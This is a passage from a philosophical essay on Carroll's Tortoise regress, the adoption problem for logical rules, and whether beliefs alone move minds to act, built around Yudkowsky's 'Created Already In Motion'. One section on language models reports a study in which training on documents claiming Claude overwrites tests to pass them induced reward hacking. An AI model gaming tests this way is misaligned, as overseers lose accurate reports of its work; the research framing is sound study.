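The first machine has no dynamics apart from storing what people type. We give it P and "if P then Q". When Q doesn't appear, we do as Achilles did and type in some hypotheticals:

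- K₁: If P, and if P then Q, then Q.
- K₂: If P, and if P then Q, and K₁, then Q.

We continue in this way up to K₁₀. The pool now contains twelve statements but not Q, and leaving the machine on for a million ticks won't add it.

The second machine has one more dynamic. At each tick it goes through every statement of the form "if X then Y" in its pool and adds Y if X is there too. If we give it P and "if P then Q", it has Q after one tick.

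| | Without the rule | With the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pool at the start | P, P → Q | P, P → Q |
| Pool after one tick | P, P → Q | P, P → Q, Q |
| Pool after ten more hypotheticals | 12 statements, without Q | 13 statements, including Q |

The ten hypotheticals are useless in both machines. The first can't do anything with them, and the second had Q before they arrived.

We could type the rule into the first machine: "Whenever the pool contains X and 'if X then Y', add Y." This accurately describes what the second machine does, but the first machine just stores it as a thirteenth statement and still doesn't have Q.

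We could also type Q into a copy of the first machine, along with P and "if P then Q". Its pool would then contain the same three statements as the second machine's pool after one tick. But only the second machine derived Q from the other two statements, which is the difference between Anna and Ben.

The toy also shows that modus ponens isn't enough for Carroll's own example. If the second machine has A, B and C, where C is "if A and B, then Z", it never adds Z, because it looks for the single statement "A and B" and has A and B only as separate entries. It needs another dynamic that joins two statements into one, and that dynamic has to be selective. A machine that joined every pair of statements it had would produce "A and B", then "A and (A and B)", and would keep adding statements endlessly, as Achilles does.

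People are also selective about which inferences they make, and not always in a helpful way. One commenter on the post noted that a person can know the word "aqueduct", and know that *aqua* is Latin for water, without noticing that one comes from the other. The commenter thought such failures happen most often because the two facts never come to mind at the same time. So most people have the modus ponens dynamic only partly. It works on short arguments when the premises are in front of them, and less well otherwise.

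### The argument in steps

The part of the post that concerns inference comes to this:

1. A mind infers Q from P and "if P then Q" only if something happens in it that takes it from accepting those statements to accepting Q.
2. Statements in a belief pool don't do anything by themselves. What happens to them depends on the mind's dynamics.
3. An argument gives a mind more statements to accept, but it doesn't give it any new dynamics.
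4. So if a mind has no dynamic that takes it from premises to conclusions, no argument will get it to infer Q.
5. Some minds do infer things.
6. So those minds have at least one such dynamic that no argument gave them.

Statements 1 and 2 are hard to deny for anyone who thinks minds are physical. Statement 3 is more doubtful. People sometimes learn new ways of reasoning from what others tell them, and a computer can receive text as data and then run it as a program. A defender of the argument can answer that the computer must already have had a dynamic for running programs, but then statement 3 needs more careful wording than Yudkowsky gives it.

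A mind needs some dynamic for drawing conclusions, but that dynamic need not be modus ponens. A mind might instead store every hypothetical "if P then Q" as "either not P, or Q", and have a dynamic that crosses out whichever option it knows to be false. Given P, this mind would cross out "not P" and be left with Q.

The word "created" also goes beyond statement 6. Even if no argument supplied a dynamic, it could have developed after the mind came into existence. It might grow as a child's brain matures, or develop through practice, as Ryle thought the ability to reason does. In *A Priori* Yudkowsky himself credits natural selection with producing brains, a process that took a very long time. A mind must be in motion before arguments can affect it, but the 2008 argument doesn't show when that motion has to begin.

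If Max Black was right that the Tortoise is impossible as described, the first machine doesn't believe that the library stays shut if today is Sunday. It only stores signs that mean this to us, and calling the place where it keeps them a "belief pool" is misleading. The argument survives this objection with a small change. The machine now lacks such beliefs, rather than having them and being unable to use them, and Achilles can't give it any by adding more signs.

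Having a dynamic is also not enough for inference, even if inference requires one. Boghossian's depressive has a dynamic that adds one thought after another, and it fits Yudkowsky's definition as well as modus ponens does. Yudkowsky doesn't explain in the post why modus ponens is inference and the depressive's dynamic is only a gloomy habit.

### Ari's second dynamic

A commenter on *Created Already In Motion*, who signed as Ari, objected that the answer begs the question. Ari was discussing the dynamic that the post proposes for action, but the objection applies equally well to modus ponens. Suppose the pool contains P and "if P then Q", and the mind has a dynamic, Dynamic 1, that adds Q. The Tortoise would say this isn't enough, because it doesn't follow that the mind will run Dynamic 1. For that it needs Dynamic 2, which runs Dynamic 1 when the pool contains P and "if P then Q". But then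 it needs Dynamic 3 to make it run Dynamic 2, and the regress continues as it did in the notebook.

Yudkowsky answered in one line: "dynamics don't say things; they do things." This is correct on his definition. Something that still needs another process to set it going is at most a description of a dynamic, like the thirteenth statement in the first machine's pool. The second machine adds Q at the next tick, without a separate step of consulting its rule and deciding whether to apply it.

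There is a sensible version of Ari's worry, though. A program saved on a disk does need something to run it. It may need an interpreter, which is a second program that reads the first one and carries it out, and the interpreter needs a processor. There can be several such levels, each running the one above. But once the processor has electricity, it responds to instructions because of how its makers wired it, so it doesn't need further instructions on how to respond. The series is therefore short and ends at the hardware, where Hofstadter said it would.

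Another commenter asked whether a silicon chip isn't technically a rock. It more or less is, but people turned silicon into computers by rearranging it, not by reasoning with it.

Ari and Yudkowsky disagreed less than this exchange suggests. Ari concluded from the dialogue that rules of inference are more fundamental than axioms, because they are the machines into which one feeds the axioms. Such a machine is very close to what Yudkowsky means by a dynamic. Ari's mistake was to let the Tortoise treat the machine itself as another input.

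### Causes and justifications

It is less clear whether the reply answers the Tortoise or addresses a different question. A dynamic explains what moves a mind to believe Z, which is Engel's question.

Yudkowsky's answer doesn't address the question about justification, as we can see by building a third machine that reasons badly. Whenever its pool contains "if X then Y" and Y, it adds X, which is the fallacy about rain and wet streets. If Ari asked what makes this machine run its rule, Yudkowsky could give the same answer, and it would be just as true. So the answer can't explain why modus ponens is a better rule. A later commenter on the post made a similar complaint, that even if we have to start somewhere, that doesn't mean we have started in the right place.

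Yudkowsky was aware of the gap. In *A Priori* he separates the question of why Occam's razor works from the question of how to argue for it to someone who doesn't accept it. If we set justification aside, he thinks the answer to the first is that we live in a simple world where there are short explanations to find, though he says he doesn't know why the world is so orderly. The second may have no answer. He says a brain can produce accurate beliefs even if human hands or natural selection built it and nobody argued it into existence, but that to be satisfied with this, one must think of rationality "in terms of engines, rather than arguments".

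We can give the same kind of answer for modus ponens. If P and "if P then Q" are both true, then so is Q, so the second machine will never add a falsehood to a pool that contains only truths. The third machine will add one when a street-cleaning lorry goes by. An engineer who wants a machine with true beliefs therefore has good reason to build the second one. But she used modus ponens to reach this conclusion, and someone who doubted the rule could fairly object to that. Yudkowsky discussed this circularity a week later in "Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom".

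So his reply to Ari stops a regress of causes, but not one of justifications. That seems a fair answer to Carroll's Tortoise, which has enough justifications but doesn't draw the conclusion because it lacks a dynamic. The reply would miss the point against Quine, whose argument about conventions would be just as strong if we had a complete description of how the brain reasons.

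## Whether a mind can acquire a rule by being told it

The 2008 argument depends on the claim that arguments give a mind more statements to accept but no new dynamics. The philosopher Saul Kripke defended a similar claim about logic in 1974, in a seminar at Princeton and a lecture at Pittsburgh. The lecture appeared half a century later as "The Question of Logic" in *Mind*, the journal that published Carroll's dialogue.

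Kripke was arguing against philosophers who thought that experience could give us reason to change our logic. Quine had suggested in 1951 that physicists might give up a law of logic to simplify quantum mechanics, and Hilary Putnam later proposed giving up the law that lets us infer "either P and Q, or P and R" from "P, and either Q or R". In Williamson's summary, Kripke replied that talk of "adopting" another logic is confused, because nobody can work out what the new system implies without already having some logic. Quine had used Carroll's regress to make this objection to Carnap in 1936. Cohnitz and Nicolai, in *How to adopt a logic*, quote Kripke's complaint that he could not see how Quine could criticise the earlier view and then offer one with the same difficulty.

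### A man who cannot apply "all"

Kripke's example concerns universal instantiation, the rule that takes us from a statement about everything of some kind to a statement about any one thing of that kind. He imagines a man who doesn't reason this way. The man believes that all ravens are black, but when Kripke asks about a raven in a dark room, he can't say what colour it is. So Kripke tells him that every universal statement implies each of its instances. The man believes him, and also agrees that "all ravens are black" is a universal statement and that "this raven is black" is one of its instances. But he still isn't sure he has to accept that this raven is black.

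Romina Birman, who wrote her 2015 dissertation on the problem under the name Romina Padró, calls a man like this Harry. Harry is more sympathetic than the Tortoise, because he is trying to learn. Fairbank and Hlobil (2025), in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, explain why he can't. To use what Kripke told him, he would first have to reason about statements:

- All universal statements imply each of their instances.
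- "All ravens are black" is a universal statement.
- So "all ravens are black" implies each of its instances.

Only then could he reason about the bird:

- All ravens are black.
- This is a raven.
- So this is black.

Harry came for help because he couldn't make the inference about the bird. But to use the help, he has to make an inference of the same form, from a claim about all universal statements to a claim about one of them. He can therefore use it only if he can already make that kind of inference. His problem is circular, unlike the Tortoise's, which involves a list that grows forever.

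Birman (2023), in *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic*, treats adopting a rule as a process with two phases. A person accepts the statement of the rule, and then, because of that, begins to reason by it. Her adoption problem is that nobody can do this with certain basic rules. People who already reason by them have nothing to adopt, and people who don't can't start this way. Fairbank and Hlobil turn the problem into four claims that can't all be true:

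1. To adopt a rule rationally, a person must be unable to reason by it beforehand, and must become able to because they accept its statement.
2. This takes two inferences, one that applies the statement of the rule to the case in hand and another that draws the conclusion.
3. With some rules, applying the statement already requires the rule.
4. People can rationally adopt any rule.

If claims 1 to 3 are true, there are rules that nobody can rationally adopt, so claim 4 is false. The argument is only that Harry can't get from the statements he accepts to the conclusion by reasoning with only the rules he already has. It doesn't predict what would happen to a real person who heard the rule.

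### Which rules the problem covers

Birman limits the problem to basic rules. According to Lixandru's *Change of Logic and the Adoption Problem* (2025), Kripke's own version was stronger and ruled out adopting any logical principle. Cohnitz and Nicolai show why the limit is needed. They imagine a learner who can't infer "something is white" from "this piece of paper is white". His teacher tells him that if a description fits some particular thing, then there is something that it fits. He agrees, looks at the paper and concludes that something is white. He can do this because applying the rule doesn't require already having it.

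He does need other rules, though. Cohnitz and Nicolai give a general recipe, which we can try out on a real dispute. Logicians of the intuitionist school don't accept that "it is not true that not P" always implies P. Suppose one of them changes her mind:

1. She accepts the rule as a general statement: for any X, if it is not true that not X, then X.
2. She believes that it is not true that the library isn't shut.
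3. She puts "the library is shut" in place of X. This gives her: if it is not true that the library isn't shut, then the library is shut.
4. By modus ponens, she concludes that the library is shut.

She used two abilities she already had, modus ponens and substitution, which here means putting a particular sentence into a general pattern. Substitution is a narrow form of universal instantiation, and Cohnitz and Nicolai think anyone who speaks a language can do it. A person who understands "Sam kisses Martin" can also understand "Martin kisses Sam", which takes the same skill of fitting words into a pattern. If they are right and Harry can speak a language, he can do more than Kripke supposed.

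Modus ponens is harder to do without, because step 4 uses it whatever the new rule is. A person who lacks it can accept that P and "if P then Q" together imply Q and still not infer Q, like Carroll's Tortoise. One borderline case is the rule for joining two statements with "and". It can't be adopted either if the learner has to join a rule's two premises before applying the rule, but it can if she only has to keep both premises in mind.

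The problem doesn't arise for someone who gives up a rule. The intuitionists stopped assuming that every statement of the form "P or not P" is true, and they didn't have to apply a new rule to do it. Most changes to logic that philosophers seriously propose also involve giving up a rule. Cohnitz and Nicolai conclude that the adoption problem doesn't threaten people who want to revise their logic, provided they already have some basic reasoning skills.

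That proviso is very close to what Yudkowsky needs. The converted intuitionist makes inferences she didn't make before because she accepted a statement. But she makes them by substituting into the statement and applying modus ponens, which she could always do. Her new pattern of inference comes from her old dynamics acting on a new premise.

### Following a rule without inferring

In *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, Boghossian and Wright (2024) attack Claim 2, that a person must infer what a rule requires before following it. The claim sounds right for some rules. A chess player who wants to castle checks that neither her king nor her rook has moved, that the squares between them are empty, and so on, and concludes that she may castle. But a tennis player can decide before a match to run to the net after his first serve and stay back after his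 second, and he can surely do this all afternoon without stopping to work out what his plan requires.

Boghossian and Wright suggest that the email rule from Boghossian's 2012 paper can guide a person directly too. They have a general reason to want this. Someone who thinks we can adopt rules of inference already holds that inferring can be a matter of following a rule. To avoid the regress Boghossian described in 2012, that person must deny that following a rule always takes an inference.

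Boghossian and Wright also ask why Harry must have the ability *before* he hears the rule. Perhaps hearing it gives him two abilities at once, to reason about ravens and to apply the rule to statements. They say that nobody writing on the problem had addressed this possibility. The point is fair against Kripke's argument but doesn't help much against Yudkowsky's. If hearing a sentence gives Harry two new dispositions, something in him must have responded to the sentence by producing them, and on Yudkowsky's definition what responded was a dynamic.

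Even without these two assumptions, Boghossian and Wright find a different problem for Harry. Suppose he understands "all" well enough to look at a tray and report that all the biscuits on it are chocolate fingers, but doesn't use such statements to draw conclusions about single biscuits. Kripke's rule contains the word "every", which Harry can understand only in the same limited way, so the rule as he understands it doesn't direct him to do anything new. If he does start to draw conclusions about single ravens, hearing the rule must have changed what he means by "all", and what he understood by it can't explain the change. The same problem arises for any logical word whose rule can't be stated without using that word.

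Lixandru concludes more simply that Harry lacks the concept *all*, so sentences containing it unsurprisingly don't help him. Children learn numbers by learning to count, not from the axioms of arithmetic, though the axioms turn out to fit what they do. Lixandru thinks Harry could learn "all" in a similar way, by playing games of seeking and finding, an idea he takes from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. Birman answers that this moves the problem from rules to meanings. That is true, but if Harry can pick up a game by joining in, it can teach him without his first having to apply a general statement about how to play it.

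Everyone in this exchange allows that hearing a sentence might *cause* someone to start reasoning in a new way. Boghossian and Wright say that this would raise no philosophical difficulty, "miraculous though that might be". Fairbank and Hlobil report that the usual reply to someone who relies on such causes is to ask how the case differs from swallowing a pill or being hit on the head. If it doesn't differ, Harry's change isn't rational. But Yudkowsky's claim was about physical systems, and the change could matter to an engineer even if it isn't rational.

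### Argument, instruction, training and direct alteration

It helps to separate four ways in which a mind might gain a rule, according to what each requires of the mind beforehand.

| Way | What happens | What must be there already |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Argument | Someone gives reasons for thinking that the rule is a good one | An ability to draw conclusions |
| Instruction | Someone says what to do | An ability to understand and obey |
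| Training | The learner repeats the behaviour until it becomes a habit | Something that turns repetition into habit |
| Direct alteration | Someone changes the learner's physical workings | Only parts that someone can rearrange |

Instruction and practice often occur together. *Changing Our Logic* (Devitt and Roberts, 2023) argues that Harry, who lacks universal instantiation, can gain it by combining them in the right way. The paper starts from psychologists' distinction between declarative knowledge, which a person can consciously represent, and procedural knowledge, which makes up a skill. This is close to Ryle's distinction between knowing *that* and knowing *how*. Someone learning the Fosbury Flop, the backwards style of high jump, begins with declarative knowledge: run up as fast as you can control, plant your foot at about 20 degrees to the bar, arch your back. She follows these instructions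 many times until the movements become automatic, and by then she may have forgotten the instructions.

Harry accepts the rule, but he can't train himself in the same way by telling himself to infer an instance from any universal statement he believes, and practising. Devitt had proposed a solution along these lines, but Roberts convinced him that it fails. Harry's instruction doesn't specify *when* to follow it, so he will infer things about random ravens and biscuits, whether or not they interest him, and fail to infer what he wants to know. To practise properly, he needs a conditional instruction that covers every case: if you want to know about some thing, and you believe that it is an F and that all Fs are G, infer that it is G. But applying this to a particular raven takes an inference very much like the ones he can't make.

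So Harry hires a coach. The coach waits until Harry believes that all the animals in a certain film talk, believes that Alex is an animal in the film, and wants to know about Alex. Then the coach says, "Infer that Alex talks," and Harry does. They repeat this with other examples until Harry begins to make such inferences without the coach. Devitt and Roberts hold that he has adopted the rule rationally, because he accepted it, saw that it would be good to reason by it, and took sensible steps to start doing so.

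Birman requires Harry's acceptance of the rule to be the only reason and the only explanation for his reasoning by it, which rules out training. Devitt and Roberts object that by this standard nobody could learn any skill from a description, including typing, playing chess and assembling Ikea furniture, because practice is always part of the explanation. They seem right about how people learn, but the dispute is partly about what to call adoption. To test the 2008 claim, we need to separate what accepting a statement can do from what practice can do, and Birman's standard does that.

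Devitt and Roberts also consider a case in which Harry accepts the rule and therefore books brain surgery that will make him reason by it. This decision is as rational as hiring the coach. They find the case less interesting because, after the decision, the surgeon changes Harry without Harry learning anything.

In both stories Harry already has many dynamics. He can weigh reasons for a decision, find a coach and obey an instruction. Devitt and Roberts mention in a footnote that he must also understand "infer" to mean the sort of thing he does when he makes other inferences, not just associating one sentence with another. Otherwise he would be unteachable. He also has a nervous system that turns repeated acts into habits, which he did not acquire through argument. The coach gives Harry a rule that no argument could have given him, but a rock, which has none of these dynamics, could not learn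 it from the same lessons.

### Programs and interpreters

Computers seem to acquire new rules much more easily than Harry does, since installing a program lets a machine do something it couldn't do before. Devitt and Roberts compare an old mechanical calculator with a modern computer. The calculator's wheels and levers add numbers by a fixed procedure that isn't written down anywhere inside it. A computer can store an adding procedure in its memory and follow it, but only because of other rules built into its hardware.

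The toy machine that only stored statements did nothing with the sentence "Whenever the pool contains X and 'if X then Y', add Y". Now suppose an engineer gives it one further dynamic, an interpreter:

- At each tick, find every statement in the pool that begins "Whenever the pool contains", and do what it describes.

With P and "if P then Q" in the pool, the sentence that used to be useless now produces Q at the next tick. The machine can acquire other rules just as easily. We could type in "Whenever the pool contains 'not not X', add X" to make it reason like the converted intuitionist, or the fallacy about rain and wet streets, which would make it reason badly.

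We can't give the original machine an interpreter by typing one in. If we type "At each tick, find every statement that begins 'Whenever the pool contains', and do what it describes", the machine stores that sentence with the others. A different interpreter that was already running could read the sentence and act on it, but then the machine would have had an interpreter before we began.

The commenter Ari made this point under *Created Already In Motion*, using Alan Turing's theory of computation. A universal Turing machine can carry out the work of any other machine when given a description of it. Ari noted that a machine without this ability can't gain it from a program, because a machine that could run such a program would already be universal. An engineer could still rebuild the machine, but that would be altering it directly rather than giving it a program.

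This gives us a better version of the doubtful step in the 2008 argument. It is too strong to claim that an argument never gives a mind new dynamics. Yudkowsky's post itself describes a mind that replaces its own source code with code it believes to be better, and an argument about which code is better could change how such a mind works. But it could do so only because the mind already had a dynamic for replacing its code. The step should therefore read:

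- An argument gives a mind a new dynamic only through dynamics that the mind already has.

Every mind that infers must still have at least one dynamic that it didn't get from an argument. To gain its first dynamic from an argument, a mind already needed another dynamic, which can't have come from an argument. One such dynamic may be enough, if it is as versatile as an interpreter. A mind created with very little in motion might get nearly all its rules from what other people tell it.

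### Telling a system something and setting it in motion

Another commenter on the 2008 post doubted that communicating a proposition to a system differs sharply from physically setting the system in motion. A spoken sentence is a sound wave, and it moves the eardrum as a finger moves a light switch. The commenter suggested that weak signals can give a programmable mind new dynamics, but can't do the same for a rock until somebody has built a machine out of it.

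On this view, telling and building differ in how much the receiver contributes. A few lines of code can make a computer draw a world map because the computer supplies the power and the circuits, and perhaps the map. A rock has none of these, so someone who wanted it to draw the map would have to supply them along with the code.

The strength of the signal can't be the whole difference, though. A singer may break a glass with a high note, whatever word she is singing. If she asks a waiter to take the glass away, she could use other words, or write the request on a napkin, and he would still take it. A change is more like the result of being told something when it depends on what the message means and other wordings would have produced it too. By this test, typing a program into a computer falls in between. The effect depends on what the program describes, but a misplaced comma can ruin it,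 and an accurate paraphrase in English may do nothing.

### Text that alters the process

Language models are a harder case because a sentence can reach them in two ways. A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text will continue, using a very large set of numbers called weights. A sentence typed into a finished model affects its reply but does not change the weights. During training, a separate program compares the model's predictions for a text with the words that actually come next, then adjusts the weights slightly to make those words more probable. A sentence used in training therefore changes how the model processes every later sentence.

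Before training begins, the weights are usually random, and the model produces gibberish. By the end it can carry out many inferences. It got this ability from text, but the text alone did not set a static thing in motion. The text would have changed nothing without a training program, which engineers wrote and ran, to adjust the weights. The text also contained enormous numbers of inferences that people had already made, so the model did not have to learn logic from statements of its rules, as Harry did. Those examples are more like what the coach offered.

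Training a model on text that describes a behaviour without giving examples of it is closer to Harry's case. Training on the sentence "this chatbot answers in German" makes that sentence more probable, but it isn't obvious that this should make the model answer in German. One might expect the model to resemble Ryle's pupil, who recited rules without reasoning by them.

Berglund, Stickland, Balesni and colleagues tested this in *Taken out of context* (2023). They trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers in German, but included no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they then asked the models to reply as Pangolin to questions in English, without reminding them of the description, the models sometimes replied in German. This worked only when the training text included many different wordings of the description, and larger models did better than smaller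 ones. The models were from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 families, which are now several generations old.

Anthropic's *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025) studied a more harmful behaviour, reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task without doing it as intended, for instance by overwriting the tests that check a piece of code. The researchers generated one set of documents claiming that Anthropic's model Claude often does this and another claiming that it doesn't. Neither set contained demonstrations. Training on these documents could make a model hack more or less, depending on what they claimed. Further training of the kind companies give models before release removed the most serious forms of the behaviour.

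These experiments are evidence against the idea that a description can only add to what a system can recite. They also make the causal route, which Boghossian and Wright thought miraculous, look fairly ordinary. The training program makes small adjustments to numbers, yet the resulting behaviour depended on the content of the descriptions. Many wordings helped in the German experiment, which suggests that the model wasn't responding to one particular string of words.

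But they don't refute the claim that no argument gives dynamics to a static thing. The training program was running throughout, and it would have adjusted the weights whatever the text contained. The models also had dynamics before they saw the descriptions, since they could already write German and continue a text in the manner of a character. Training on the descriptions connected the name Pangolin to something they already knew how to do.

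A closer test of Kripke's claim would need a model that can't go from "all" to an instance. Researchers would train it on many wordings of the rule, with no examples of anyone using it, and then ask it about the raven. The Pangolin models could already do something much like what Harry can't do with his ravens, because behaving as described required them to apply a general description of Pangolin's answers to a particular question.

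## The step from drawing a conclusion to acting on it

Carroll's Tortoise never draws its conclusion. In the last part of *Created Already In Motion*, Yudkowsky considers a mind that draws its conclusions but does not act on them.

### The toddler on the tracks

He gives this mind modus ponens and two beliefs, for which he reuses Carroll's letters:

- (A) If there is a toddler on the railway line, pulling the toddler off is fuzzle.
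- (B) A toddler is on the railway line.

"Fuzzle" is a made-up label that a mind can attach to actions. From A and B the mind infers that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle. Yudkowsky calls such beliefs futile unless the mind also has this dynamic:

- When the belief pool contains "X is fuzzle", send X to the action system.

The action system is whatever turns a plan into movement. To see what the dynamic adds, we can give the toy machine that had modus ponens a mechanical arm and put it beside a railway line. We type in A and B, and after one tick the pool contains "pulling the toddler off is fuzzle". The arm doesn't move, because nothing connects it to the pool.

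Achilles would respond with another premise, and Yudkowsky tries the obvious one:

- (C) If the pool contains "X is fuzzle", then sending X to the action system is fuzzle.

Suppose the machine can fill in X and check what its own pool contains. It concludes that sending "pull the toddler off" to the action system is fuzzle. But this conclusion also has the form "X is fuzzle", so C applies to it too, and at the next tick the machine concludes that sending *that* to the action system is fuzzle. It can keep adding a line like this at every tick forever, while the train gets closer.

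The result looks like Achilles' notebook, but the Tortoise gets stuck because it won't infer, while this machine infers everything it can and its arm still doesn't move. The endless series isn't the cause, since the arm was just as still before we typed in C. If we build in the dynamic, the arm moves at the next tick without needing C.

Yudkowsky's last candidate is more ambitious. He allows that careful arguments about how minds work might prove this:

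- (D) Minds that send fuzzle plans to the action system are more fuzzle than minds that don't.

The machine can accept D and conclude that it would be a more fuzzle machine if someone connected the arm, but it still won't move. D helps only a mind that already has a dynamic for replacing its source code with code it believes to be more fuzzle. Such a mind could accept D, install the missing dynamic and rescue the toddler. But it was never completely inert, because it already acted on its beliefs about which source code was more fuzzle. D let it extend this to beliefs about toddlers.

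The dynamic works the same way whichever action has the label "fuzzle". If A had been "if there is a toddler on the railway line, waving at the driver is fuzzle", the arm would have waved at the driver.

### Whether "fuzzle" only means "chosen"

A commenter on the post objected that all Yudkowsky tells us about fuzzle is that things with this label go to the action system. But that is true of anything a system decides to do, moral or not, so "fuzzle", as described, means "chosen". If this is right, Yudkowsky's claim is trivial, because a mind with no tendency to carry out its choices hasn't really chosen anything.

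The objection doesn't quite fit the passage, because Yudkowsky describes minds in which the label leads to no action, and in those minds it can't mean "chosen". Even if A means "if a toddler is on the tracks, I choose to pull them off", a mind that merely stored this sentence wouldn't have made the choice when a toddler appeared. It would still need something to move it from seeing the toddler to choosing.

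But the commenter is right that we need to know more about the label. Perhaps believing that an action is fuzzle partly consists in being disposed to do it, in which case a mind without the dynamic has no beliefs about fuzzle, only marks that look like them. Or perhaps the disposition is separate from the belief, and a mind could be fully convinced that rescuing toddlers is fuzzle yet have no inclination to rescue one. Yudkowsky avoids choosing between these views by using a made-up word, but the choice is harder to avoid with "right" and "ought", which people already use.

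Another commenter took "fuzzle" to mean "morally right" but thought that people's action systems are at work before they have any idea of fuzzleness. In this view, people then apply the word to the kind of thing they already do, and after that someone can get them to do something new by calling it fuzzle.

### Internalism and the Humean theory

Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging that one ought to do something gives one some motivation to do it. The motivation may be weak. A man who judges that he ought to visit his aunt may go to the cinema instead, but an internalist expects him to feel some motivation to visit her. Besson (2019), in *Logical Expressivism and Carroll's Regress*, notes that many versions cover only people who are rational, psychologically normal or morally perceptive.

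The Humean theory of motivation, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, is the view that no belief of any kind moves anyone to act without a separate desire. A woman who believes there is beer in the fridge won't get one unless she wants a beer, or something else she thinks a beer will bring her.

Philosophers often combine internalism, the view that moral judgements motivate people, with the Humean theory, the view that beliefs alone don't. In *The motivation argument and motivational internalism*, Eggers discusses the argument from these two premises to the conclusion that moral judgements aren't simply beliefs. Anyone who thinks they are must reject at least one of the premises.

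Michael Smith gave the best-known modern argument for the Humean theory in *The Moral Problem* (1994). It relies on what philosophers call direction of fit, a distinction that Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) made popular. Beliefs are supposed to match the world, while desires are supposed to get the world to match them. Smith explains the difference by what each state tends to do. If Anna believes that the library is open and then finds its door locked, her belief tends to disappear. If she *wants* it to be open, the locked door doesn't remove the desire, which inclines her to do something about the door, such as ring the caretaker. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

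1. Anyone who acts for a reason has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world is supposed to fit.
3. A state that the world is supposed to fit is a desire, not a belief.
4. So anyone who acts for a reason has a desire.

Beliefs still have a job on this account. Anna won't ring the caretaker unless she believes that he has a key.

Statement 3 is the most doubtful. It rules out a single mental state that fits in both directions. A judgement that one ought to return a notebook would be such a state if it inclined one to return the notebook but disappeared if one learned that the notebook was one's own. The usual reason for denying that such states exist is that people can apparently keep the judgement and lose the inclination.

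### Three claims and a missing premise

With these definitions we can separate three claims, each of which goes further than the one before.

| Claim | What would refute it |
| --- | --- |
| The inference claim | A mind that draws a conclusion by means of nothing but accepted premises |
| The action claim | A mind that acts on a conclusion by means of nothing but accepted premises |
| The Humean theory | A mind that acts on its beliefs without a separate desire |

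The argument for the inference claim also supports the action claim. Anna and Ben shared all their beliefs about the library, but only Anna had inferred that it was closed. Now suppose that Carla and Dev are standing by the railway line. Both accept that there is a toddler on the tracks and that they ought to pull the toddler off. Carla does it, and Dev watches. Dev can also accept that people should do what they ought to do, along with any other premise Carla accepts, and still go on watching. So accepting an extra premise isn't what moves Carla to act.

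The action claim is, if anything, easier to establish than the inference claim. We could make the Tortoise believe Z without inferring it by typing Z into its belief pool. We can't produce an action this way, because an action isn't a statement. Typing "the toddler is off the tracks" only gives the machine a false belief. *Norms, reasons and reasoning* treats reasoning with modus ponens as something people do. If that is right, the inference claim is the action claim applied to one kind of action.

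An internalist can accept all this. Max Black denied that the Tortoise is possible as described. An internalist can similarly deny that Dev sincerely judges that he ought to act, because if he did, he would feel some inclination to act. On this view, the disposition comes with the judgement, but it still isn't a further premise.

The Humean theory doesn't follow from the action claim in the same way. Carla has something that isn't a premise, but we haven't shown that it is a desire. To get there we need to add:

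- Whatever takes a mind from its beliefs to an action is a desire, and this desire is a separate state from those beliefs.

The regress can't establish this premise by itself. If it showed that only a desire could take us from a list of statements to an action, it should also show that only a desire could take us from A and B to Z. But the toy machine gets Q from P and "if P then Q" because of how we built it, and it would be odd to insist that it must *want* to believe what follows from its beliefs. Logical expressivists accept something close to this for people. They hold that knowing modus ponens is a favourable attitude towards drawing conclusions of that kind. A leading argument for their view is that nothing else avoids Carroll's regress. Besson compares this argument with a similar one in ethics and thinks it fails.

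Whether the missing premise is true also depends on what we count as a desire. *How Moral Knowledge Motivates*, a doctoral thesis from Durham, distinguishes seven conceptions of desire. If a desire is any state that disposes a mind to act, then the fuzzle dynamic is a desire to do whatever is fuzzle, and the Humean theory adds little to the action claim beyond calling that disposition a desire. If desires are a narrower group of states, like thirst, the theory is a much stronger claim, but the machine with the arm looks like a counterexample. It acts because it contains "pulling the toddler off is fuzzle" and because of its wiring, and it is hard to find anything like thirst in it. Simon Blackburn and James Dreier have argued from the regress towards the Humean theory, and Thomas Nagel and G. F. Schueler have given reasons to doubt that step.

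### People who judge and do not act

Yudkowsky ends his post by saying that this is why nobody can argue fuzzleness into a rock. But a rock has no beliefs either, so the fact that it rescues no one doesn't tell us what turns a belief into an action.

Weakness of will is a better test. A man judges that it would be best to go to bed, but he watches another episode instead. Donald Davidson wrote a well-known essay on how this is possible. The man has drawn the conclusion and is physically able to act on it, so his case fits the action claim. It also shows that the fuzzle dynamic is too simple for people, since it sends every fuzzle plan to the action system. A more realistic dynamic would let several plans compete and send the strongest. A Humean will say that the man wanted the episode more than he wanted sleep. An opponent can reply that his judgement had some power to move him but was outweighed,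 so the case doesn't settle the dispute. It is also consistent with internalism, as long as he felt some reluctance to press play.

A woman with severe depression may see that ringing her sister would be the best thing to do, agree with every reason for it, and prefer no other plan, yet still not stir. If she has no motivation at all, her case refutes unrestricted internalism, but not the versions that cover only psychologically normal people. A Humean would naturally say that her judgement remains but her desire has gone. This would support the second half of the missing premise, that the two are separate states. However, her judgement might normally move her without help, and the illness might be blocking it. A blown fuse stops a light switch from working, but it doesn't show that the switch never turned on the light. Or she may still want to ring her sister and be unable to turn that desire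 into movement. We would need to know much more about depression to tell which of these explanations is right.

The amoralist is the hardest case for an internalist. An amoralist sincerely judges that certain things are wrong but is never moved by those judgements, despite being full of energy and pursuing other goals competently. According to Besson, David Brink argued that such a person is possible. Smith replied that the amoralist isn't really competent with moral words. An amoralist who calls theft wrong would then mean something like "what other people call wrong".

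The action claim holds whether Brink or Smith is right. On Brink's view, the amoralist is an example of a mind that has the moral conclusion but lacks what would lead it to act. On Smith's view, there is no such mind, because anyone who has the conclusion also has some disposition to act on it. The dispute does affect whether the fuzzle passage describes *moral* judgement. Yudkowsky's mind can be certain that a rescue is fuzzle and feel no pull towards it, whereas Smith holds that nobody believes an act is right without feeling some pull towards it.

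### The stone tablet

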